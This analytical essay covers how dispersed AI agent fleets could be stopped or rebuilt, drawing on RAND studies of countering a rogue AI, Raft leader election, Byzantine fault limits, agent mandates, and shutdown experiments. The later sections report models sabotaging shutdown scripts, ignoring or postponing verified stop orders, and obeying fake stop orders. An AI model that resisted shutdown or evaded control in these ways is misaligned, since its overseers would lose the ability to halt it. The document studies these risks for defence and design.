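Botnets are an imperfect guide to AI actors. Infected machines mostly follow a fixed program, and as far as these accounts show, human operators did the rebuilding. AI copies that could rebuild their own network might need days instead of months. But a capable AI model usually needs expensive processors, which are fewer and easier to find than the home computers, almost any of which can run a bot. A lawful company like the freight firm also has a known address and known suppliers, so an attacker wouldn't need a crawler to find it.

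### Three global measures against a dispersed AI

Police had months to clean up Emotet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a much worse case for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed that an AI outside human control had spread around the world, or soon would, and was an imminent threat to the US government and human welfare. He asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice to counter it worldwide.

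One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. This is an attempt to hit every copy without finding any of them. But Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take about 150 weapons:

> 15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

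Nobody knows how many computers an electromagnetic pulse would disable. A building with metal walls and no windows can reduce the strength of the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse would probably do more harm to power grids, which people would need in order to fight the AI. The attack would also look to other nuclear states like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

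Shutting down the internet would target communication between copies. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it: interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the name system, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. Many companies control routing, and most of the important ones are probably outside the United States. The name system looks easier to disable, because twelve organisations operate its root servers and nine of them are headquartered in American territory. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store numerical addresses and avoid using names.

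Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few of these carry a large share of the traffic, so an attacker could slow the internet without cutting every connection. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would keep running where they were, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate the search.

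The last option is to release other AI tools against it. One kind would spread quickly and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would look for copies and delete them. This is the only one of the three measures that addresses finding the copies. He thinks it is relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A hunter might also have whole data centres to run on, while its target had to steal computing power.

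The difficulty is keeping control of the hunter. Restrictions that keep it obedient may make it too slow or too weak to win, and the rogue AI might find and use any off switch built into the hunter. Nobody has yet shown that one AI program can remove another that is resisting.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore very important. His study is a preliminary look at an extreme case, and it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. It gives little reason to think that an ordinary fleet, or a group like the July agents, would be as hard to stop.

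### Whom should a government strike?

A government may also not know whose AI it is facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. About 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted different responses depending on the culprit. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.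 They couldn't mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

The second half was set a week later, when the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications, isolating possibly compromised data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

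Four runs of a two-hour exercise aren't enough to predict what a real government would do, and RAND wrote the scenario to include a loss of control. But the July incident shows that the problem is real. If Hugging Face had known from the start whose agents were attacking it, calling OpenAI might have been its most effective strike.

The attacker also needs to know who is responsible for the agents to decide which head is worth attacking. If the agents work for a government, threatening that government may get them called off. If they have escaped from a careless company, the company is the attacker's best ally, and striking its staff or signing keys could destroy the only means of issuing a stop order.

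### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States may prefer to strike before an AI has spread. A 2025 proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction applies this idea to deterrence. Its supporters argue that if one state came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, secretly interfering with its training if possible and bombing data centres if necessary. States that expect this response should not try to build such AI. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

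The test for a head gives some support to the idea of striking the buildings where a model is trained. Training a leading model can take thousands of processors in a few large buildings for months. Those buildings are much easier to find and hit than scattered copies, and replacing them could take a year or more. But once training has finished, the owner can copy the weights elsewhere, perhaps within minutes. Destroying the buildings may then no longer matter, so a rival has a strong reason to strike early rather than wait for certainty.

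That requires the rival to know how far the project has got. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can see, and that a bystander can't see the use of AI in this way. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection to the deterrence proposal. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Rivals could miss a breakthrough, or attack because they wrongly believe one has happened.

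In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The threats differ because a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under this proposal a state threatens to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival's project will become. The victim might see such an attack as unprovoked aggression and retaliate.

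Sabotage may also do too little damage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, reviews why publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less strategically than expected. He expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. If he's right, sabotage is becoming a more credible threat, although AI could also help defenders find and repair the damage.

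Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI systems and suppliers more resilient and prepare for opponents' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Such resilience conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only while every project remains vulnerable. A state that can ride out an attack has less reason to panic, but also less reason to hold back.

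I think the observability problem is the most serious of these objections, because better weapons don't solve it. States could reduce it by allowing inspections, but a state that trusts inspections enough to rely on them may not need the threat as much.

### What a strike can cost the attacker

Owners who expect a strike will prepare for it, sometimes in ways that make everyone less safe. The freight company might let its copies spend more without approval, let a deputy take over after a shorter silence, or store copies on computers that it can't easily reach. Each step makes the fleet harder to decapitate, but also makes a mistaken or hijacked copy harder to stop. Eisenhower accepted the same kind of risk with his advance orders.

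Fear can also make an owner act first. Suppose an owner thinks a rival will strike with probability q, and that such a strike has a 0.9 chance of disabling its fleet. Losing the fleet would cost L, and starting a conflict now would cost C. If starting the conflict would reliably prevent the loss, it looks worthwhile when:

> q × 0.9 × L > C

If L is ten times C, this happens once q is above about 11 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, and any sign that the owner is preparing to act will raise its estimate of q. Two sides that would both rather wait could therefore end up fighting. A fleet that can survive the first strike makes this less likely, because it reduces the 0.9.

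A strike that removes everyone who could call off the copies also removes everyone who could negotiate for them. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, the rogue AI didn't communicate, so the participants had to guess what it wanted. They said they needed to understand its motives better before they could talk to it. An attacker who has killed the only person with authority over a fleet could be in much the same position.

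Botnet defenders can likewise choose between sinkholing a network and partitioning it by cutting the links between its machines. Rossow and colleagues regarded partitioning as a last resort, because afterwards it is nearly impossible to regain control or try anything else. Sinkholing keeps a channel to the machines open, so defenders can see which ones are still infected and change their approach later.

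An attacker who wants a fleet to stop, not just fall apart, has a reason to spare whoever can order a halt, along with the keys and connections needed to deliver the order. Isolating the manager is safer than killing her in this respect, because the attacker can restore her link once she agrees to terms. But the attacker has to trust her to order the halt, since she could use the same link to order the fleet to keep fighting.

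## How could the surviving copies agree on a new leader?

Suppose an attacker has disabled the freight company's orchestrator, and nobody at the company can reach the 300 copies to start another. The copies still have the plan, and any of them could take over, since they all run from the same weights. But if two take over, they may book the same containers twice. The copies therefore have to notice that the orchestrator is down and agree on exactly one replacement. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than forty years, so we know fairly precisely how many copies an attacker has to disable to prevent them from agreeing.

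### Is the leader dead, slow or cut off?

The other copies cannot tell whether a silent leader has crashed, is still thinking or has lost its network connection. Systems usually handle this by having the leader send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the other copies start to replace the leader.

Suppose the orchestrator sends a heartbeat every second and the network loses 5 per cent of them at random. Copies that reacted to a single missed heartbeat would try to replace a healthy leader almost 29,000 times a week. If they waited for three misses in a row, this would happen about 72 times a week, and if they waited for five, only about once every five or six weeks. But waiting for five misses takes five seconds, which is half of a ten-second auction. Losses also tend to come in bursts, and an attacker who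 can block messages can cause one.

Language models make silence harder to interpret because their speed varies so much. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same competition mathematics problems. In an average round, the fastest answered in 5.8 seconds and the slowest in 370.6. The company couldn't solve this by allowing extra time for one slow model, because the slowest model changed from round to round. On easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in half the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42 per cent.

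Ruan and colleagues use heartbeats to detect crashed processes and a separate time limit on answers to detect stalled models. The time limit is needed because the program around a model can send heartbeats while the model thinks, and would keep sending them if the model were stuck in a loop.

### Why no procedure can guarantee agreement

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that this difficulty has no complete solution. In their setting, each member of a group starts with a 0 or a 1, and the group has to agree on one of the two. Every message arrives exactly once and unaltered, but it may take any length of time, and the members have no clocks for timeouts. No fixed procedure can then guarantee a decision if even one member might stop without warning.

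The first of the proof's two steps shows that the group must have some starting position from which it could still decide either way. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the result. Changing the members' values one at a time, from a start that leads to 0 to a start that leads to 1, would then flip the result when some single member's value changed. But if that member stopped before sending anything, the others would see the same messages in both cases and would have to decide the same way, which is a contradiction.

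In the second step, Fischer and colleagues consider any undecided position and any message waiting for delivery. They show that the network can always deliver other messages first, in an order that leaves the group undecided after the waiting message arrives. By repeating this, the network can deliver every message without the group ever deciding.

Such an order would be very unlikely on an ordinary network. It's more of a worry if an attacker can choose which messages to delay. Even so, Fischer and colleagues stress that the result doesn't make agreement impossible in practice. A group can decide if it can assume something about how long messages take, or if it accepts a procedure that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

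"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" also proves that the surviving members can always reach a decision, even without clocks, if more than half of the group is alive and all the deaths happened before the procedure began. So a group can recover more easily from losses that end before an election starts than from further losses during it. An attacker who expects an election may want to hold back part of the attack until the election is under way.

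### How Raft elects a leader

Practical systems usually ensure that slow messages can delay a decision but can't cause two conflicting ones. Raft, a 2014 procedure that many databases use, works this way, typically with groups of five members. The freight company could therefore let five of its copies keep the official record and choose the leader, which the other 295 would follow.

1. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. Suppose the leader of term 7 goes silent.
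2. Each of the other voters has picked a random timeout, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds. The first one to run out of time starts term 8, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. A voter has one vote per term and gives it to the first acceptable candidate that asks. It refuses any candidate whose record is less up to date than its own.
4. A candidate wins if it gets votes from a majority of the whole group, which includes any dead members. It then starts sending heartbeats.
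5. If nobody wins, the voters pick new random timeouts and try again in term 9.

Two candidates can't both win term 8, because any two groups of three voters out of five share at least one voter, who has only one vote.

Random timeouts make elections much faster. Raft's designers repeatedly crashed the leader of a group of five servers and measured how long the group took to replace it. When all the timeouts were equal, elections consistently took more than ten seconds because several servers kept running at once and splitting the vote. With 5 milliseconds of variation, the median time was 287 milliseconds. With 50 milliseconds of variation, the longest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. At that speed, the freight company could lose its leader and still bid in a ten-second auction, as long as the new leader already has the plan.

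The rule about up-to-date records is there to make sure it does. In Raft, an entry becomes final only when a majority of the group has stored it. Suppose copy 1, the leader, records a booking for 50 containers, copies 2 and 3 store the entry, and copy 1 then dies. Copies 4 and 5 haven't received it. If copy 4 stands for election, it can get its own vote and copy 5's, but copies 2 and 3 will refuse, because their records are newer. Only copy 2 or copy 3 can win, and both know about the booking. (To compare two records, a voter looks at which one's last entry comes from the later term. If the terms are the same, the longer record counts as newer.)

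Raft protects only what the leader puts in the shared record. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a store for language-model agents in which only the leader's machine tracked which version of the data each agent had read. If that machine crashed, the new leader couldn't detect that an agent was working from an old version. The fix was to copy this information to the other members. To test this, the researchers killed the leader, changed the data and had an agent submit an update based on the old version, which the new leader should reject.

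### Two cases with five voters

In the first case, a network fault separates copies 1 and 2 from copies 3, 4 and 5 while copy 1 is leading term 7. Copies 3, 4 and 5 stop receiving heartbeats from copy 1 and elect copy 3 as the leader of term 8. Copy 1 may still act as leader, which is the beginning of a split brain. But it can't make any new entry final, because three copies must store the entry and copy 1 can reach only two, including itself. When the link returns, copy 1 receives the higher term number, steps down and replaces its unfinished entries with copy 3's.

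If copy 3 had been the leader before the fault, the larger side would have carried on as before. Copies 1 and 2 would have held elections that neither could win.

In the second case, an attacker destroys copies 3, 4 and 5. Copies 1 and 2 are undamaged, can communicate with each other and may have the complete record. But they have only two of the five votes, so they cannot elect a leader.

The two surviving copies can't tell whether the other three are dead or cut off by a broken link. If two copies could elect a leader whenever they lost touch with the rest, they would also do so when the link was broken, and the company would have two leaders spending one budget. Raft prevents this by requiring a majority of all five copies to elect a leader, which leaves the two survivors paralyzed if the others are dead. The company could reduce the disruption by letting a minority do things that are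 harmless to duplicate, such as watching prices.

So an attacker who can identify the five voters needs to destroy only three, even if the other 295 copies survive. More voters would make this harder, but each decision would then need more replies.

The two survivors can't simply declare themselves a group of two, because Raft requires a majority of the old group to approve any change of membership. However, a group that loses its members slowly can shrink after each loss. The remaining four can vote to become a group of four, then three can vote to become a group of three, and then two can become a group of two. The same three losses would then leave a working group. This gives an attacker a strong reason to disable all three at once, or at least faster than the group can remove dead members.

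After a sudden loss, someone outside the group has to step in. The manager could declare that copies 1 and 2 are now the whole group, but she would have to be sure that the other three were dead or unable to act. She would also become a head for recovery, since nobody else could restart the elections.

### Stopping an old leader that comes back

Term numbers stop a returning leader from directing the group, because the other voters reject anything from an earlier term. But the company's bank doesn't take part in Raft elections. In the first case, copy 1 might lose contact with three of the voters but still reach the bank and pay a deposit.

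One protection is to make leadership expire. The company could let a leader act for only three seconds after a majority last confirmed it. The other copies would wait slightly longer than that before letting a new leader act, in case the clocks run at different speeds. A leader that has lost contact with the majority therefore stops without anyone having to reach it, but replacing a leader takes longer. With a three-second limit, the company can still bid in a ten-second auction after losing its leader, but a 30-second limit would make the leader a head for that auction again.

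An expiry time doesn't cover every case. Copy 1 might check that it still has two seconds left, freeze for a minute and then send the payment. This is a real risk with a language model that can take six minutes to answer.

The company can therefore also put the term number in every order, inside the signed text so that nobody can change it. The bank remembers the highest number it has seen and refuses anything lower. Once an order from term 8 has arrived, a late order from term 7 is worthless, even if its signature is valid. If nothing from term 8 has arrived yet, however, the bank will still accept the old order. A new leader should therefore announce its term to every bank and shipping line before it does anything else, and each of them has to agree to check the numbers. (Agent D had no such protection when it took over B's file in July, and relied on B to stand aside.)

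### When some of the voters are corrupted

Raft assumes that a faulty member may stop responding but never breaks the rules. A hijacked copy could break them, for example by voting twice. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it can behave in any way. The term comes from a 1982 paper about generals who have to agree on a plan although some may be traitors. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also applies it to agents that follow the rules but give wrong answers, because the other agents can't tell them from saboteurs.

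Suppose an attacker has hijacked copy 5, and copies 1 and 2 both stand for election. Copy 3 votes for copy 1, copy 4 votes for copy 2, and copy 5 secretly votes for both. Each candidate has three votes, including its own, so term 8 has two leaders, even though the same five copies could have tolerated two crashes.

Requiring four votes out of five fixes this. Any two sets of four share at least three members, and at most one of those is corrupted, so two candidates could win only if an honest copy voted twice. The four honest copies can still elect a leader if the corrupted one refuses to vote.

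The same reasoning gives the general limit. Let n be the number of voters and f the number that may be corrupted. The group can't insist on more than n − f votes, because the corrupted members may stay silent. Any two sets of n − f voters have at least n − 2f members in common. To be sure that at least one of these is honest, the group needs:

> n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

If members can only crash, 2f + 1 are enough, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes.

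| Voters | Crashed members tolerated | Corrupted members tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 300 | 149 | 99 |

*The Six Sigma Agent* treats a model's wrong answers like crashes so that it can use the smaller number. This seems reasonable for accidental mistakes, if each agent gives everyone the same answer and a reliable program counts the answers. It isn't safe against a hijacked copy that sends different answers to different copies.

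Tolerating more liars can also take longer. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a classical result that exact agreement needs at least one more round of messages than the number of liars to be tolerated, so tolerating 99 liars takes at least 100 rounds. Ordinary software could finish 100 rounds in seconds. If a language model had to think for 29 seconds in each round, the median in Ruan and colleagues' hardest test, the election would take almost 50 minutes.

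An honest majority can be enough if messages arrive within a known time and agents sign them. Jo assumed both for a leaderless system, which still chose an honest answer with six dishonest scorers out of fourteen, more than the limit would otherwise allow. An attacker who can delay messages beyond that time would remove this advantage.

### Do copies of one model fail separately?

The limit of 99 is useful only if the company has good reason to think that no more than 99 copies will be corrupted. That can be a sensible guess for ordinary servers with different software and administrators, because an attacker has to break into them one by one. But a single misleading message might corrupt all 300 copies of one model.

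The mathematics still holds in that case. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume only that there are no more than f failures, not that the failures are statistically independent. But shared weaknesses make it hard to justify any particular f. These weaknesses can also lie outside the model, for example in a corrupted search index or a tool that all the voters use. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore treats different providers and prompts as reasons to hope for independence, not as proof of it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites a study by Knight and Leveson, who found that even programs that people wrote independently for the same job can fail together.

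*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives an idea of how much copies overlap. It measured how often agents were wrong about the same forecasting questions. Between agents running on the same model, the correlation was 0.679. With N agents and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is roughly:

> N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

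Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 300 copies are worth only about 1.5. A market of ten honest copies got 67.6 per cent of the questions right, slightly less than the 70.2 per cent that one agent got alone. Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.396, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Voting in a Raft election is much easier than forecasting, because a copy only has to compare two records and remember whether it has already voted. Ordinary software can do that without the model's judgment. The overlap matters when the copies have to use judgment, such as when deciding whether the current leader has been hijacked.

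Using several models helps, but three are enough only if the attacker disables a model rather than corrupts it. With three models and 100 copies on each, corrupting one model creates 100 corrupted voters, one more than a group of 300 can tolerate. With four models and 75 copies on each, the group can tolerate one corrupted model, as long as the same attack doesn't work on another.

### Can language models run the election themselves?

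The voters described so far follow exact rules. Researchers have also tested whether language models can reach agreement just by talking to each other, as the July agents did.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each agent could message only its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent had to state whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in 19 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 69 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 100 per cent. Success fell as groups grew, and with 100 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash it was close to zero on every task tested, including leader election. Some groups agreed on a method too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a method of their own without telling their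 neighbours.

These agents were all honest, and none disappeared during the election. Newer models would presumably do better. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already describes leader election as a task that agents in this test solve reliably, though only the stronger models in small groups do. In the paper's own experiments on other coordination tasks, agents did better with a partial outline of a known procedure than when they had to invent one. The freight company could give its copies such an outline before anything goes wrong.

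AI agents can struggle to agree even when nothing depends on the choice. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents running on two small Qwen3 models had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the whole numbers they had started with. They succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without saboteurs, and groups of four did better (46.6 per cent) than groups of sixteen (33.3 per cent). Just mentioning that saboteurs might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

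Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real saboteurs to eight honest agents. The groups often failed to agree on any number, though they rarely agreed on a bad one. Causing that failure may be enough for someone attempting decapitation, because the surviving copies have no leader until they agree on one.

Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents on a small Llama model to agree on a number between 0 and 50 while saboteurs tried to prevent agreement. In one set of ten trials with two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed only once, although in theory a group of 17 can tolerate five saboteurs. The researchers then added an old remedy, a filter that removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before each agent saw the list, and the agents agreed in all ten trials.

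These are small samples, and the saboteurs were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that a smarter saboteur could choose numbers within the honest range. The filter also works only on values that can be sorted from lowest to highest. Candidates for leader have no such order, so a fleet would need a different method to choose among them.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that classical procedures don't transfer easily to language models because a model may answer the same message differently each time, its messages have no guaranteed format, and their meaning can drift as agents pass them on. It therefore seems best to let ordinary software count votes and check term numbers while the models work on the task.

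Ruan and colleagues' system elects a leader much as Raft does, and the leader then collects the agents' answers and sends them round for revision. Agents can change their answers during revision, so the system accepts an answer only after it has kept its support for several rounds, rather than as soon as a majority backs it. When a small Llama model saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it changed 64 of its 100 answers to general-knowledge questions, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one. The system was 1.2 to 20 times faster than the alternatives, mainly because it didn't wait for the slowest agent. But it assumes that agents can fail only by ceasing to respond, so it doesn't protect against a hijacked leader.

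The fleet could also try to manage without a leader, as in Jo's system, to avoid losing time to bad leaders. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found an advantage in ordinary work too. Slow agents caused a median delay of 2.64 seconds in teams with tasks assigned in advance, compared with 1.42 seconds in teams that divided the work themselves. But a leaderless fleet still needs a way to stop two copies from claiming the same job. If it uses a shared list that five machines maintain by majority vote, an attacker can stop the fleet from claiming new jobs by destroying three of those machines.

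## What should a successor inherit, and can the rightful owner still shut the system down?

An election decides which copy leads, but not what the leader may do. In a database this hardly matters, because the new leader does the same narrow job as the old one. But the freight company's orchestrator can spend money, book containers and start new copies, and the winner of a half-second vote would get all these powers unless the company limited them. The company can let the copies elect a successor quickly and still give it much less power than the old orchestrator had.

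### Who takes over?

When the orchestrator stops responding, the next copy on a fixed list could take over, the copies could elect a successor, control could return to named people, or the fleet could go without a successor.

| Rule | Who could exploit it | If the old orchestrator was only slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Anyone who has hijacked the next copy on the list and can silence the first | Two leaders may give orders until the old one learns that it has lost the job |
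| Election | Anyone who controls enough voters or can delay their messages | Work pauses briefly, but the old leader can't record new decisions without a majority |
| Named people | Anyone who can impersonate, coerce or isolate them | Someone gets an unnecessary call, and new work waits for an answer |
| No successor | Anyone who simply wants the work to stop | The fleet stops for nothing |

A fixed list of successors is quick because it needs no votes, but an attacker who reads it knows in advance which copy to hijack. Returning control to people seems safer, as long as the copies can recognise the right people. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, drafts an imaginary standard from 2035 under which humans would inherit AI agents whose owners had died, lost their keys or abandoned them. The strongest attack on this standard is for a synthetic human to pose as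 the heir.

Only a rule that allows no successor prevents anyone from gaining control of the fleet by silencing its leader, but that rule also makes the fleet trivially easy to decapitate.

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the successor receives. If it may only finish jobs already under way, replacing a healthy orchestrator causes some confusion. If it gets the whole budget, an attacker has a good reason to fake the alarm. The company could therefore let an elected copy handle routine work and leave everything else to named people.

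### A mandate for the network-defence agents

Suppose the freight company also has 40 agents that defend its computers against intruders. An orchestrator directs them, and two security managers can approve changes. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the orchestrator stops responding and neither manager answers the phone. An attacker may have removed all three, or one machine may have crashed while two people were asleep. The remaining agents elect a successor with these powers:

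| Action | Normal rule | Under the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing blocks and firewall rules in place | Orchestrator decides | Continues |
| Watch the company's network and keep records | Orchestrator decides | Continues |
| Disconnect an infected company machine | Orchestrator decides | Only machines on the managers' list |
| Install a software update | Needs one manager | Only if a manager has already approved it |
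| Start new agents | Up to 60 in total | Only to replace lost ones, up to 40 |
| Give an agent new passwords or wider access | Needs one manager | Not until a manager returns |
| Change the stop rules or the list of managers | Needs both managers | Not until both return |
| Act against computers outside the company | Never | Never |

The successor can continue work that people have approved, as long as someone can undo it. Half-finished jobs need their own rule, because a half-installed update may be worse than either the old version or the new one. The successor could finish the update if a manager had approved it and reverse it if not.

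The ban on acting against outsiders matters more than usual here because nobody is available to check who the outsider is. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used another company's customer as a base. An automatic counterattack could easily have hit that customer.

According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), one way a delegated agent can depart from its mandate is for its authority to expand beyond the intended scope. In an emergency, each expansion can look sensible. For example, if an intruder has reached a server the agents can't enter, the successor may reason that it needs an administrator's password. The company should therefore limit the agents' authority through their credentials as well as their instructions.

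The mandate also needs an end date. Suppose that after an alarm there is an even chance that someone with authority responds in any six-hour period. The chance that nobody has responded is then:

> after 12 hours: 0.5² = 25%
>
> after 24 hours: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%
>
> after 48 hours: 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

A 12-hour mandate would often expire by accident. A 48-hour mandate rarely would, but an attacker who had hijacked the successor could keep its powers for two days. The company could withdraw the successor's power to disconnect machines after 24 hours and its other powers after 48. These figures assume that the managers are away by chance. If an attacker has detained them, waiting won't help much, so the company should also let someone in another city renew the mandate.

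When the mandate ends, the agents shouldn't switch everything off at once. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares stopping AI with stopping other dangerous systems, such as a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order that ends in a safe state. For the freight company, a safe state might be one in which the agents make no more decisions but ordinary firewall software keeps the existing blocks in place. This can't last long, because the blocks will gradually go out of date.

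The successor shouldn't receive the old orchestrator's key, because whoever disabled the orchestrator may have copied it. A credential service outside the fleet can cancel that key and issue the successor a new one that covers only the actions in the table and expires with the mandate. The managers keep their own keys. If the attacker has disabled the credential service too, the successor can use only the credentials the agents already hold.

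If the old orchestrator comes back on Saturday afternoon, it rejoins as an ordinary agent and hands over its records. The others ignore its orders because its term number is out of date. It doesn't automatically resume its old role, since an attacker may have controlled it while it was away. A returning manager outranks the successor, but someone with a stolen password would look like that manager. The company could therefore let either manager halt the agents or narrow their powers, but require both to agree before widening them.

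Before giving up a job, the successor should also check that someone else is doing it. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent came to believe, from messages it received, that another station had taken over, so it switched off life-support equipment. It restored the equipment one watch later.

Removing the orchestrator and both managers still helps an attacker. The remaining agents can't respond to an intrusion if doing so requires new access, and the attacker can wait for the mandate to run out. The company accepts this because the same limits would apply to anyone who hijacked the successor.

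### When a lawful shutdown looks like an attack

Now suppose the agents themselves begin to lock customers out, and the company decides to shut them down. Staff stop the orchestrator, cancel credentials and switch off one site after another. The agents still running detect that their leader is missing, their credentials have failed and other agents are disappearing. They would detect the same things during an attack, so they elect a successor and start replacements, as the company designed them to do.

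The company made R, the replacement time, short so that the agents could recover from a strike, but a short R also makes the agents harder for the company to shut down, even if none of them values its own survival. If staff shut down one site an hour and the agents need 20 minutes to rebuild a site elsewhere, the shutdown will never finish. OpenAI's shutdown in July took ten days, even though nobody had designed that group to survive.

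The company should therefore withdraw the permission to start new agents before it stops the existing ones. Perez notes that a halted system may already have scheduled tasks and sent instructions, so the company then has to deal with those too.

### Do current models stop when someone tells them to?

The best-known evidence that models resist shutdown comes from Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Partway through a set of tasks, they told each model that a script was about to shut it down. According to Perez, some models sabotaged the script in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist.

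*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets the same study more sceptically. It argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance in a puzzle like this shows that future models would resist when the result would be catastrophic. Perez cites a benchmark of ordinary, harmless situations in which models resisted about 16 per cent of the time.

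An agent may also have a good reason to ignore a stop order, because a stranger could have written it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) separated this caution from resistance in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a stop order into recorded sessions of agents doing software work and gave the model a tool to check whether a trusted operator had signed it. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models.

They also ran a smaller set of tests with no way to verify the order. In another set, they hid a fake order inside files or query results that the agent read as part of its work, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for one of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2:

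| Model | Didn't stop when it could verify the order | Didn't stop when it couldn't | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

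Biyani and colleagues found that, without verification, the models that were hardest to fool also tended to ignore genuine orders. Verification greatly reduced this problem for most models. Fable 5 went from ignoring almost a quarter of genuine orders to ignoring none, which suggests that much of its earlier refusal was caution.

Letting models verify shutdown orders didn't solve the problem completely. In a set of real developers' sessions, the models failed to stop in only 1.4 per cent of tests, but in 61 per cent of those failures the model had already checked the order and learned that it was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one order and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. In the tests without verification, most models that didn't stop carried on with the task without refusing, so an owner watching only for refusals would have missed them.

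Small failure rates matter more for a large fleet. If each of the freight company's 300 copies has a 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring a genuine order, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is:

> 0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

On average about one copy would continue, and it could rebuild the fleet if it could start others. Copies of one model probably don't fail independently, so it's more likely that either all of them stop or quite a few continue.

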